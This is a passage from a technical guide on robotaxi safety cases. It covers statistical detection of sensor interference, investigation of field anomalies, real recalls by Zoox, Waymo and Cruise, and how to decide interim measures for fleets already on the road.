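A threshold of nine would hardly ever cause a false alert, but it would also miss most modest attacks. If interference raised the expected number from two to five for a day, the count would reach nine only 7 per cent of the time. It would reach six 38 per cent of the time, but a threshold of six would also cause a false alert every two months. That seems acceptable for one indicator, but with 20 indicators at the same setting, the company would have a false alert every three days.

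The calculation's weakest assumption is that the alarm rate is constant. If heavy rain triples the natural rate, the expected number of alarms is six, and the chance of nine or more is 15 per cent. The company should compare wet days with other wet days and adjust for the distance driven. It should also recalculate the baseline after every software release, because an update to the stereo matching can change the alarm rate by itself.

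### Finding clusters that the fleet total hides

An attack at one junction adds few alarms to the fleet's total. At the fleet's normal rate of two alarms a day, the company expects 14 a week. The chance of 17 or more in a normal week is about 0.24, so a week with 17 would not stand out.

Suppose the fleet's roads consist of 1,000 segments with equal traffic and equal natural alarm rates. Each would average 0.014 natural alarms a week, and the chance of three or more on a particular segment in a week is about 0.00000045. A cluster on any segment would interest the company, so it has to multiply that chance by 1,000, which gives about 0.00045 a week. Natural causes would therefore produce such a cluster somewhere in the network about once in 42 years. If three of the week's 17 alarms occurred on one segment, they would deserve attention even though the total does not.

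Multiplying by the number of segments is essential, because an analyst who noticed the cluster first and then calculated the chance for that segment alone would overstate the evidence a thousandfold. For the same reason, the company should fix the segment boundaries and the one-week period before it looks at the data. If analysts can redraw the boundaries around a few nearby alarms, they will find clusters very often.

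In practice, a fleet drives some road segments much more than others. If the road outside the depot accounts for a tenth of the fleet's distance, the expected number of alarms there is 1.4 a week, and three or more will occur about one week in six. Each segment therefore needs its own expected number, based on how far the fleet drove there. A cluster can also have a permanent cause other than interference, such as a striped fence that triggers alarms every week.

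Tape on a sensor moves with the vehicle, so the alarms it causes will be spread across the map. The company can look for it by grouping the same alarms by vehicle. With 500 vehicles that drive equal distances, each would average 0.028 alarms a week, and the chance that at least one vehicle has three or more in a week is about 0.0018. A dirty or misaligned camera would produce the same pattern, and is much more common than tape.

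### Why nearly all alarms will be false

Suppose someone really attacks the fleet once per 10 million km, and the disagreement indicator catches 90 per cent of attacks. Over 10 million km, which takes the fleet 100 days, natural causes produce 200 alarms and attacks produce 0.9. The share of alarms that come from attacks is

0.9 / (200 + 0.9) = 0.0045

or about 0.45 per cent. An analyst would look at more than 220 alarms, on average, for each real attack. After a few months without finding one, most people would stop looking carefully.

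Better detection hardly helps, because even an indicator that caught every attack would raise the share only to 0.5 per cent. Cutting natural alarms to a tenth, for example by excluding fences that the company has already examined, would raise it to 4.3 per cent, but an attacker could then work beside a known fence without triggering an alarm. Requiring two indicators to trigger together, such as a disagreement and an unexplained stop, would also cut false alarms, but it would miss every attack that triggers only one.

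The invented rate of two alarms per 100,000 km is also very low by the standards of published detectors. At an average of 25 km/h, the fleet covers 100,000 km in 4,000 hours of driving. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second produces 144 million scans in that time, so two alarms amount to one per 72 million scans. A detector that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of scans, the upper limit that Cho and colleagues report for ADoPT, would flag more than 14 million a day. False alarms tend to come in runs, so merging consecutive ones would reduce the number a lot, but it would still be far above two.

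Even a test with no errors can be too small to show that errors are rare. MirrorGuard removed no object-height points from the vehicle's path in two public recordings of city driving, but those recordings contain only 459 scans, or about 46 seconds of driving. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of scans with a wrong removal is 0.65 per cent, which would still allow more than 900,000 such scans a day across the fleet. A company should run a detector on weeks of its own recorded driving and count the alarms before relying on it.

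Because few alarms come from real attacks, single alarms are useful mainly as data for counts and clusters. A single alarm with a serious outcome, such as a near miss with a pedestrian, still needs attention. Deciding what to do with the alarms that pass these filters is part of investigating field anomalies.

### Attacks that leave the sensors in agreement

If an attack deceives all the sensors in the same way, as in the simulation by Khan and Hasan, there is no disagreement between sensors to count. On a real road, the two false signals might briefly slip out of alignment and cause a disagreement or a flicker, but a single physical object would not cause disagreement in this way. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports that, in tests on recorded driving data, one plausible 3D object can degrade both camera-only detection and camera-LiDAR fusion. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites earlier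 work in which one object was used to attack camera, LiDAR and radar together. Adding radar to the fictional fleet would therefore make consistent deception harder, but wouldn't rule it out.

A phantom obstacle that appears consistently across sensors may still show up as unexplained braking, or as a cluster of stops at one place. A real obstacle hidden from all the sensors is worse, because they all show a clear road and nothing triggers braking. The remaining evidence might be LiDAR points in the vehicle's path that the software didn't assign to any object, or a different view from another robotaxi a minute later, and without such evidence the first sign could be a collision.

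*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) lists the rate of correlated failures across several sensors as an example SPI. It would be the right indicator for C4, but it's hard to measure because the company needs an independent way to know what was there. People can label a random sample of recorded scenes, which would reveal common failures. But if both sensors are wrong about one obstacle in 100 million, a labelled sample of 10,000 obstacles will almost certainly contain no such errors. A low count on the disagreement indicator is therefore evidence for C2 but provides very little evidence about C4.

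### What a quiet record can't show

Suppose the fictional fleet drove 36.5 million km in the year before *Illusion of Depth* appeared, with no known attacks. If its indicators would have caught every attack, the 95 per cent upper bound on that year's attack rate is about 3 divided by the distance, or one attack per 12 million km.

That bound applies only to the year in which the company collected the data. It assumes a constant rate, which the publication of a new attack can change suddenly. A fleet could have an excellent record only because nobody knew how to attack it. A new paper doesn't change the natural causes of alarms, so the old data remain useful as a baseline for alarms with those causes.

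To make a claim about the attack rate after publication, the company has to start counting again from the publication date. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate is below one per 10 million km takes 30 million km without a detected attack. At 100,000 km a day, that is 300 days if the indicators detect every attack and 333 days if they detect 90 per cent. If they can't detect the attack at all, no amount of driving can support the claim. The rate could also rise again after this period, when someone releases code or the equipment gets cheaper.

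## Investigating field anomalies that might be interference

A field anomaly is vehicle behaviour or sensor data that occurs in service and that the safety case did not predict. Suppose the fictional fleet raises three alarms on one road segment in a week, and each time the cameras place a wall at 43 m while the LiDAR places it at 30 m. The repetition is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the cause could be new paint, a software bug or an attack using a projector.

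The company can't investigate every alarm this thoroughly, since there may be more than 220 alarms for each real attack. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes the depth of a crash investigation as a balance between the resources available and the information needed. A full investigation makes sense for anomalies that involve near misses, occur in clusters or keep happening to one vehicle.

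### Saving the data before the vehicle overwrites it

Suppose each vehicle's sensors produce 1 gigabyte of raw data a second and the vehicle can store 8 terabytes. It holds only the last 2.2 hours of driving, so the data will be gone when an analyst opens the alarm the next morning. The vehicle therefore has to save the data automatically when the alarm goes off. Saving the 30 seconds before the alarm and the 30 seconds after it takes 60 gigabytes, which is manageable at two alarms a day.

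The half-minute before the alarm matters because the cause can come well before the effect. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how sensor errors spread through a driving system. They found that making a modern LiDAR report a false object within 5 m is still difficult. A more feasible attack creates a false moving vehicle farther away, which leads the prediction software to expect a collision. The robotaxi then brakes hard even though the false vehicle never came close, and a recording that began with the braking would not show why.

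The saved file should include the raw images and LiDAR returns, each sensor's own distance estimate, the software version, the calibration settings and sensor self-test results. The company should also tell every vehicle to save its data from that stretch of road for the next few days, even if it raises no alarm, so investigators can compare the incident with ordinary passes. If the case might reach the police, the company should restrict access to the original files and log everyone who opens them.

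### What event recorders leave out

Records from the recorders that regulations require can't replace this data. The UN regulation on event data recorders (EDRs), the crash recorders in ordinary cars, excludes the vehicle's location and the date and time of the event from the recorded data, according to the text on EUR-Lex. An investigator with only that record could not work out which wall the vehicle had passed.

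Automated vehicles also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs, under UN guidance from April 2026 it records time-stamped events, such as the vehicle leaving its ODD, and continuous data around triggering events such as collisions. A correction to the draft of Regulation 185 in the same month made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. At 40 km/h, the images would cover the last 78 m before the trigger, which would help explain many crashes. But the three robotaxis passed the wall without a collision, so their recorders might have kept no images.

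The UN group responsible for these recorders approved definitions for "detected objects" in February, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). An object-level log stores what the software concluded, such as "pedestrian, 22 m ahead, for 0.6 seconds". That entry could have any of these causes:

| Cause of the entry | What the raw data could show |
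|---|---|
| A pedestrian who stepped back | A person in the images, with matching LiDAR points |
| A picture of a person on a bus | A flat surface at the distance of the bus |
| A reflection in a shop window | LiDAR points that seem to lie behind the glass |
| False LiDAR points from a laser | Points with nothing to match them in the images |
| A software error | Nothing at that position in either sensor's data |

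Object-level logs are even less useful when an attack hides an obstacle. The software never detects the obstacle, so the log has no entry for it and looks the same as a log from an empty road.

### Narrowing down the cause

Faults and weather are the quickest causes to check. The engineers look at cleaning and repair records, recent software releases, rain and the angle of the sun. The three alarms came from different vehicles, so a dirty lens or tape on one vehicle's sensor is an unlikely explanation.

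Next, investigators replay the raw data through the same software version. If the error doesn't recur, they look for a timing or hardware problem. If it does, they change one thing at a time, for example by masking a wall, until the error disappears. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates a similar method for simulated accidents by changing both the scene and the software's settings. Such tools don't always find a cause. *ACAV* (2024), which analyses accident recordings, found none for 142 of the recordings in an evaluation that included deliberately injected faults.

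In the replay, the cameras overestimate the wall's distance by 43 per cent throughout the approach. Stereo software produces this constant percentage error when it consistently matches a stripe with its neighbour. If a camera were misaligned, the percentage error would shrink as the vehicle approached. With the fleet's cameras, a constant error of 10 pixels turns 30 m into 43 m, but it turns 20 m into 25 m, which is only 25 per cent too far. Misalignment would also affect the measured distance to every other object in view.

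Other vehicles' passes can reveal when the cause is present. Suppose robotaxis passed the wall 700 times that week, 70 of them after dark, and all three alarms came after dark. If darkness were irrelevant, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. If the engineers compared 20 such factors before noticing this one, the chance of finding a match this strong by coincidence is closer to 1 in 50, which is still a good reason to visit the site at night. A permanent street lamp wouldn't explain why the other 67 night-time passes were normal.

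At night, the inspector finds that a shop across the road projects decorative stripes onto the wall during evening events. At noon, the wall would have looked plain. The shop doesn't intend to interfere with vehicles, but its lights have much the same effect as the projected pattern in *Illusion of Depth*.

### How confident the attribution can be

The engineers would also have compared the anomaly with the attacks in their log of screened papers. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* proposes "attack fingerprinting", which characterises an attack by how much it changes the steering or speed, adds to the computing load and slows the system's responses. The researchers measured these effects on a small platform that steers from camera images, so a robotaxi company would need to collect its own fingerprints. Knowing what attackers need can also help, because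 Khan and colleagues found that published attacks requiring no inside knowledge of the software mostly target cameras.

A match with a published attack usually identifies the mechanism but not the intent. Zhang and colleagues include a category for attack errors that are indistinguishable from ordinary faults. The shop's lights would have closely matched a published attack, and so would Feng and colleagues' example of a Tesla that braked for a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard.

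Bayes' rule shows how little a match adds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack)

In the invented figures used to set alarm thresholds, about 0.45 per cent of alarms came from attacks. Suppose an attack would produce this signature 90 per cent of the time and an innocent cause 30 per cent of the time. A match then triples the odds of an attack, but raises its probability to only 1.3 per cent. If the inspector had also found an unattended projector aimed at the traffic, and that was 200 times as likely with an attack as without one, the probability would be 73 per cent.

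The company can record its conclusion on a scale like this:

| Finding | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Unexplained | None; the record lists the causes ruled out and the data missing |
| Accidental cause | The error appears with the suspected cause and disappears without it, and nothing suggests intent |
| Human cause, intent unknown | As above, and somebody put the cause there |
| Probable interference | Signs that somebody aimed it at vehicles, such as its return after removal |
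| Confirmed interference | Recovered equipment, video of the person or an admission |

The shop owner's explanation fits the times of the alarms, so the lights are an accidental cause. Many anomalies will stay unexplained. *Forensics and security issues in the Internet of Things* (2023) attributes the difficulty of identifying people who attack vehicles to a lack of documentation and sound forensic tools.

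### Why the safety case can't wait for the attribution

The replay confirmed an error of 13 m. C2 allows only 2 m, so it was false as worded, whatever the cause. The engineers should have opened a defeater card that day and marked C1, the claim that the vehicle doesn't hit obstacles, as unsupported until they had checked that fusion used the LiDAR distance. If they had waited to learn about the shop, the safety case would have contained a claim they knew to be false, and if an anomaly is never explained, waiting for the cause would leave such a claim in place indefinitely.

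If the company has explicitly excluded criminal acts from its claims and accepted the risk, a manager can fairly argue that a crime is not a design failure, just as nobody expects a car to withstand a brick thrown from a bridge. C2 has no such exclusion, and adding one would require the company to estimate how often these acts happen.

Even C4, which concerns deliberate interference, doesn't depend on anyone's intent. If a common object accidentally makes both ranging sensors wrong at once, somebody could use it on purpose, so C4 is false even if nobody has tried. A single event may not falsify a claim about a rate, though, because it only adds to the count.

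The 2026 recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows how a single event without injuries can lead to a change across a whole fleet. These dates come from the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), and from an earlier version of it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June | An empty robotaxi enters a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It brakes hard, tries to steer away and stops, then reverses with remote guidance |
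| 22 June to 8 July | Zoox investigates the cause, looks for similar events and develops a software update |
| 25 June | Zoox notifies NHTSA, as its exemption from some vehicle rules requires |
| 7 July | Zoox's Safety Committee decides on a recall |
| 8 July | Zoox files the recall for all 105 vehicles, with an interim measure in place but no update released |
| 15 July | Zoox releases the update to every affected vehicle in use on public roads |
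| 16 July | Zoox files an amended report |

Zoox completed the fix 25 days after the event. It found no similar event in its records and left the form's cause field blank, but still concluded that the software might fail to detect heavy smoke. The vehicle would have had the same weakness and needed the same update if somebody had made the smoke on purpose.

Zoox may have had reasons beyond engineering to act on one event. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US vehicle safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. This was already a known problem in 2023, when KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reported that San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 cases in six months of self-driving cars getting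 in the way of rescue operations.

In an earlier Zoox case involving false braking, NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports that sudden braking had led to rear-end collisions. Zoox identified hard-braking events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, and gave NHTSA data on them. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. One of the four didn't meet the criteria for a crash report, so a count based only on those reports would have missed it.

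Zoox had updated the software on all affected vehicles by November 2024 and filed a recall in March 2025. In the filing, Zoox said the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision". The false moving vehicle that Zhang and colleagues describe would lead to the same mistake, so Zoox's description alone couldn't rule out an attack, although nothing in NHTSA's account suggests one. A claim like C5, that the vehicle doesn't brake hard without cause, would have been false with or without an attack.

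### Known interference with robotaxis

In the best-known interference with robotaxis, which needed no electronics, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested against the cars one week in July 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets to make them stop. On its most successful night that week, the group stopped about 10 vehicles (Mission Local, 2023). That was roughly 2.5 per cent of the Waymo and Cruise cars on the streets at night, which KQED's figures suggest numbered around 400.

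It isn't clear whether using a cone to stop a car counts as a perception attack. The activists believed the cars treat a cone as a sign of an emergency, but Waymo called their understanding incorrect, and neither company explained to reporters why the cars stopped. If the software correctly recognised the cone and followed a rule to stop, its perception worked. If the cone blocked a sensor, the case is closer to a perception attack.

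Later cases have mostly involved obstruction and damage. People burned Waymo vehicles during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, though Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether they had chosen the cars deliberately. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has egged Waymo vehicles about 30 times since the service began there in September 2026. He has also blocked them with his own car and with cones.

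There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously deceiving the sensors of a robotaxi in public service with the kinds of attack that researchers publish. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because an attack becomes public only after several steps, any of which can fail. Suppose half of all attacks raise an alarm, the company saves enough data in half of those cases, investigators establish intent in a fifth of the cases with enough data, and a fifth of those findings are made public. Then only 1 per cent of attacks would become public.

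Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles (435 million km) without a driver, according to Stumpf. With no confirmed attacks over that distance, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attack rate would be one per 145 million km if every attack became public, but one per 1.45 million km if only 1 per cent did. The fictional fleet drives 1.45 million km in about two weeks. The absence of confirmed attacks is better evidence about attacks that injure people, because police, regulators and lawyers are more likely to examine those.

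### Where intent matters

Whether the interference is deliberate affects how often the company should expect it to return. The shop's stripes will trigger alarms whenever the lights are on, until the owner changes them. An attacker can move to another street, adapt to a fix or inspire imitators. One of Safe Street Rebel's posts had about 4.6 million views within days. The company's alarm thresholds are based on events arriving independently and at a constant rate. If it expects the same of deliberate events, it will underestimate how quickly they can multiply.

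Intent also affects who needs to know. A confirmed attack belongs in the company's cybersecurity reports and in a warning to Auto-ISAC, while an accidental cause belongs in its safety reports. When the intent is unknown, the company should use both channels, because an event that meets a safety reporting threshold must be reported to the authority whatever its cause.

The police may not be able to do much. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the Denver case said they didn't believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage. San Francisco prosecutors charged a man over several Waymo incidents in August 2025, but the listed charges were for vandalism (San Francisco District Attorney, *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES*, 2025). A projected pattern leaves no mark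 on the vehicle, so the company would need recordings that show a danger to people.

The choice of remedy can depend on intent too. Police might stop a person with a projector, while the shop only needs a polite request, but the stereo software still needs work in both cases. A remedy aimed only at the attacker can also create a new hazard. Software that ignored cones would defeat the San Francisco protesters, but it would also ignore cones like those firefighters used to block lanes at the Zoox scene. Robotaxis already miss some closures. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

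### How two teams can lose the same case

Suppose the three wall alarms reach both the safety team and the security team. A safety engineer recognises a known weakness of stereo cameras, sees that fusion corrected the distance, and closes the case. A security analyst finds no intrusion in the vehicles' network logs and also closes it. Each assumes that the other team will look into the stripes, so nobody visits the wall. The machine-learning team may then train on the images, and the cameras may get better at measuring that wall without anyone asking why stripes appeared on it.

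A safety team can miss a perception failure that is first investigated as an attack. If the security team investigates a possible laser attack, finds no culprit and closes the case as "not an attack", the safety team may never learn that the LiDAR missed an obstacle.

The company can prevent this by opening one investigation per anomaly, owned by the person responsible for the safety case. The safety team determines whether every affected claim still holds, and the security team determines whether somebody caused the anomaly deliberately. The owner keeps the investigation open until both teams have signed an answer, because a claim can fail without an attacker and an attacker can exploit a known camera weakness. The security team's answer can be "unexplained".

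## Deciding what to do with vehicles already on the road

D1, the fictional company's defeater against C2, is open again because the striped wall caused a 13 m camera error that the test boards had not produced on the track. The company's engineers need about 30 days to fix the stereo software. Until then, 500 robotaxis have a weakness that anyone can read about in *Illusion of Depth*, and someone has to decide whether to keep them on the road and under what conditions.

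### The options

| Option | Time needed | What it restores in the argument | Side effects | Fresh approval or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with a recorded justification | Hours to days | Nothing; a named person accepts the risk for a fixed period | Easy to renew without thinking | No approval; a recall if the weakness is a defect |
| Add monitoring | Days | Nothing directly, but it limits how long an attack can go unnoticed | More alarms to check | Usually neither |
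| Narrow the ODD or lower speeds | Hours to days | The claim, for the roads and speeds that remain | Fewer or slower trips; other drivers may overtake | Can serve as an interim recall remedy; widening the ODD again may need permission |
| Update software remotely | Weeks | The claim, if tests on the released version support it | More false braking; new faults | May need an extended approval; a recall if the weakness is a defect |
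| Change hardware | Months to years | Can make the sensors more independent, which supports C3 and C4 | A mixed fleet; new calibration | Often needs approval; a recall if the weakness is a defect |
| Suspend service | Hours | Nothing, but nobody depends on the claim while the vehicles are parked | Passengers travel some other way, which may be riskier | None to stop; restarting may need permission |

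In the United States, a company may have to file a recall even if it has already fixed every vehicle.

Waymo's response to flooded roads shows how quickly a company can narrow an ODD. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty vehicles detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists the restriction as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

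Lifting a restriction can take much longer than imposing one. If a regulator has written the limits into a permit, the company needs the regulator's agreement to change them. Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) define a separate application for changing the operational parameters of a deployment permit. New hardware can also need regulatory approval. In August 2026, after the DMV had approved Waymo's wider ODD and its new Ojai vehicle, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a revised passenger safety plan for both (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

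Curran and colleagues point out that defending perception software by training it on attack examples may slightly reduce its performance in normal conditions, and that some defences against direct attacks on sensors require new hardware.

### An interim decision for the fictional fleet

All the inputs in this example are invented. At 100,000 km a day, a 30-day fix means 3 million km of driving with the weakness. Suppose someone attempts the attack once per 1 to 10 million km, 20 per cent of attempts succeed, and 5 per cent of successes injure someone. The expected number of injuries is

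distance × attempts per km × P(success) × P(injury | success)

| Attempt rate | Attempts in 30 days | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10 million km | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| One per 1 million km | 3 | 0.03 |
| One per 100,000 km | 30 | 0.3 |

The last row allows for a tenfold jump in the attempt rate after publication. The attempt rate dominates the result because it is by far the least certain input, varying by a factor of 100 in the table. The company can measure the success rate on a track and estimate the chance of injury from vehicle speeds and crash statistics, and might get each right to within a factor of two or three. Past driving can't narrow the range of attempt rates, because most of the fleet's record predates publication.

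Attempts may not be spread evenly over the network either. If someone leaves a pattern at a junction that the fleet passes 200 times a day, the same success and injury rates give 40 successes and two injuries a day.

#### Deciding by expected harm

Suspending service could cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that human taxi drivers have one injury crash per million km and the robotaxis half as many. If every passenger took a taxi instead, suspending the fleet for 30 days would add 1.5 injury crashes and prevent 0.003 to 0.03 injuries from attacks. The injuries prevented would match the crashes added only if there were about 150 attempted attacks in the 30 days, or five a day.

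This comparison favours continuing by a wide margin, but the margin depends on a robotaxi crash rate measured before the attack was published. Some passengers would also take a train or stay at home if the service stopped. And an operator whose fleet is much safer than human drivers could use the same argument to leave almost any rare defect unfixed forever. Waymo did not use its safety record to excuse its school-bus violations. Its safety chief said the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that its vehicles' behaviour "should be better", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

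#### Deciding by plausible worst case

The company plans for the attack pattern at the busy junction. If its analysts can close a road segment after three alarms, and every successful attack raises an alarm, the expected harm at that junction falls from two injuries a day to 0.15 in total. This reduction is a strong reason to add monitoring and to give someone on the night shift the authority to close a street. If the attack left no trace in the data, the same reasoning would favour keeping vehicles away from places where the attack could work, or suspending the vehicles.

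This method's weakness is that someone can always imagine a worse case. If a company suspended service for 30 days after each of the six papers it fully analyses in a year, its vehicles would be off the road for about half the year.

#### Deciding by a preset rule

The company can also decide in advance how quickly it must respond to a defeater. For example, it might require an interim measure within one working day for any serious defeater. It would then stop the affected operation after 30 days unless it had refuted or mitigated the defeater, or someone outside the project had accepted the risk in writing.

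A 30-day deadline can be applied without knowing the attempt rate, and it prevents a temporary decision from becoming permanent by default. But the choice of 30 days is arbitrary, and engineers may release a poor fix to meet the deadline or rate the defeater as less serious to avoid it.

#### What the fictional company might do

A reasonable approach is to set the deadline by the preset rule, choose interim measures based on the worst case, and use expected harm to check that those measures don't cause more injuries than they prevent. Making vehicles brake for whichever sensor reports the nearer obstacle, for example, would fail that check. Two sensor disagreements a day add up to 60 in 30 days. If the nearer reading is wrong half the time, the vehicles brake needlessly 30 times. If one needless stop in 500 leads to an injury from a rear-end collision, the expected harm is 0.06 injuries,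 twice the upper estimate for the attack before any jump in the attempt rate.

Lowering speeds is a better choice. A robotaxi that brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs 18 m to stop from 40 km/h but only 10 m from 30 km/h, ignoring reaction time. The wall made distances appear 43 per cent too long, an error of about 8 m at 18 m and 4 m at 10 m. C2 is still false at the lower speed, but the vehicle loses less braking distance to the error, and any collision is less severe.

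The company therefore keeps its vehicles on the road for up to 30 days, limits their speed to 30 km/h near known striped surfaces, and stops using any road segment with three disagreements in a day. It also finishes testing whether fusion corrects steady false distances. If fusion doesn't, C1 has no remaining support for patterned obstacles, and the company has to reconsider suspension before the 30 days are up.

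### Waymo's school-bus recall

The official record of Waymo's school-bus violations shows in unusual detail how a company finds a weakness in a fleet already in service and only partly fixes it, although no attack was involved. US drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's vehicles have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then classified some vehicles as blocking a stopped bus, and they drove on.

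Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and detected the first known event through field monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal schedule, and the fix reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions.

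The first event and the end of the rollout were eight weeks apart. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so they covered about 16 million miles (26 million km) in between. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils travel to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, which also lists less drastic options that Waymo apparently didn't use, such as putting safety drivers in the vehicles or avoiding bus positions shown in tracking software. A restriction to school hours would have suspended service for a few hours a day in one city.

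The violations continued after the fix. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. The rollout had only begun that day, so some of those five may have involved vehicles that had not yet received the update.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident on 12 January 2026. The vehicle stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the software could have passed a test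 that left out the remote assistant, because the vehicle's behaviour also depended on that person's answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix therefore didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the rollout of the fix ended. If NHTSA counted incidents for the 50 weeks after that, an unchanged weekly rate would put about 85 per cent of them after the fix. "Most" could mean a smaller share, which would imply that the rate fell. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents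 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees and reports it, and schools close for the summer.

### Cruise's suspension in 2023

Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, lost its service over one collision and how it reported it. Earlier, in August 2023, Cruise had agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet at the California DMV's request, after a different collision, with a fire engine. Halving a fleet halves the exposure to a weakness but doesn't restore the safety case claims that the weakness undermines.

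On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 6 m. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and testing because it found that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later.

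In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update. Cruise estimated in its filing that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, the fictional fleet could expect 0.02 to 0.19 such collisions in 30 days, and continuing to operate would have been the better choice under the expected-harm comparison.

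Cruise's software was easier to repair than its credibility with regulators. The company later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA about the collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, and an analysis prepared for the California Assembly in 2026 lists both permits as lost. The case gives a company with an open defeater a strong reason to show the regulator the worst evidence first, because even a sound interim decision is of little use if the regulator no longer believes the evidence behind it.

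### Checking that a remedy worked

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows the risk of lifting a restriction too early. In April 2026 its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how they handled closures. On 18 May seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software between 16 and 29 June, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

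Waymo vehicles had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV wrote the restriction into Waymo's permit, and the company also withdrew from freeways elsewhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and the interim remedy was to keep them off freeways.

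A company should therefore decide what evidence will end a restriction before it starts work on the fix. Field data can supply that evidence if the problem was frequent. The school-bus filing lists 12 citations in about 50 days, or 0.24 a day. At that rate, another 12 or 13 days would bring three more on average, so the company would need that many days without a citation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all. To show that the rate had fallen to a tenth, it would need 125 days without one, counting only days when schools are open. Waymo filed its recall 23 days after finishing the rollout. Even if there were no citations in that time, the data could have shown only that the rate had roughly halved.

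Field data are much less useful for checking a defence against an attack, because the fleet may never meet the attack whether or not the defence works. The company has to repeat its attack tests, including the adaptive ones, on the exact version it plans to release. The fictional company can also test at the striped wall by asking the shop to switch on its lights and then driving vehicles past. If they made 299 passes without an error, that would put the error rate there below 1 per cent.

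The tests also have to cover every part of the system the claim depends on, including remote assistants. The company should compare false braking before and after the release, since a fix for C2 could make C5 false.
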